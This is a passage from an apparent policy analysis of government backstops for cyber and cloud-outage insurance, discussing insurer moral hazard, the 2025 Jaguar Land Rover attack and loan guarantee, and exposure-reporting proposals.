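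Insurers would become less careful too. If the government pays everything above $20 million per event, an insurer no longer has a financial reason to limit how many of its customers depend on one provider. The American terrorism scheme makes insurers keep a share of losses above their deductible, so they have some reason to be careful. But keeping 20 percent here would raise the reserve to about $218 million and add nearly $22,000 to each premium, so firms would again refuse to buy. A charge that rose with the number of customers on one provider would work better, if the government could find out which customers depended on which provider.

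These objections are strongest for outages, where customers can choose a second provider. They are weaker for firms that could not survive the loss or have no practical alternative. Patching does not prevent outages, so a backstop for them would not make customers patch less against them.

Governments may end up paying even without a formal scheme. In September 2025, after a cyber attack halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, the British government announced that it would guarantee a £1.5 billion bank loan to the company to support it and its suppliers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber events by cost, estimated the total damage at about £1.9 billion across some 5,000 organisations. According to press reports, the company had not finished arranging cyber insurance before the attack. Many suppliers lost income because Jaguar Land Rover stopped buying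 from them, which no security measure of their own could have prevented.

The guarantee was much less generous than a backstop, since the company has to repay the loan. If the guarantee lowered the interest rate by two percentage points, the company would save £30 million a year on the full loan, which is small beside the damage and a weak reason on its own to go uninsured. Large employers may still expect a government to rescue them, but small firms cannot. People who expect a rescue insure too little, as Hofmann argued about disaster victims. A formal scheme could at least charge for its help in advance and set security conditions.

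The case for creating a backstop now is weaker, because reinsurance is plentiful and a backstop could replace money that investors already offer. Insurers have barely begun to price the risks of AI agents, but GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that private cover for these risks, with limits in the billions, is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

American insurers already have to price hypothetical terrorist attacks for the federal government, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Before promising anything, a government could do this for cloud failures too, by having each insurer report what it would owe if a named provider stopped for a week. The total would show how much of the loss insurers would pay and how much the exclusions leave with customers.
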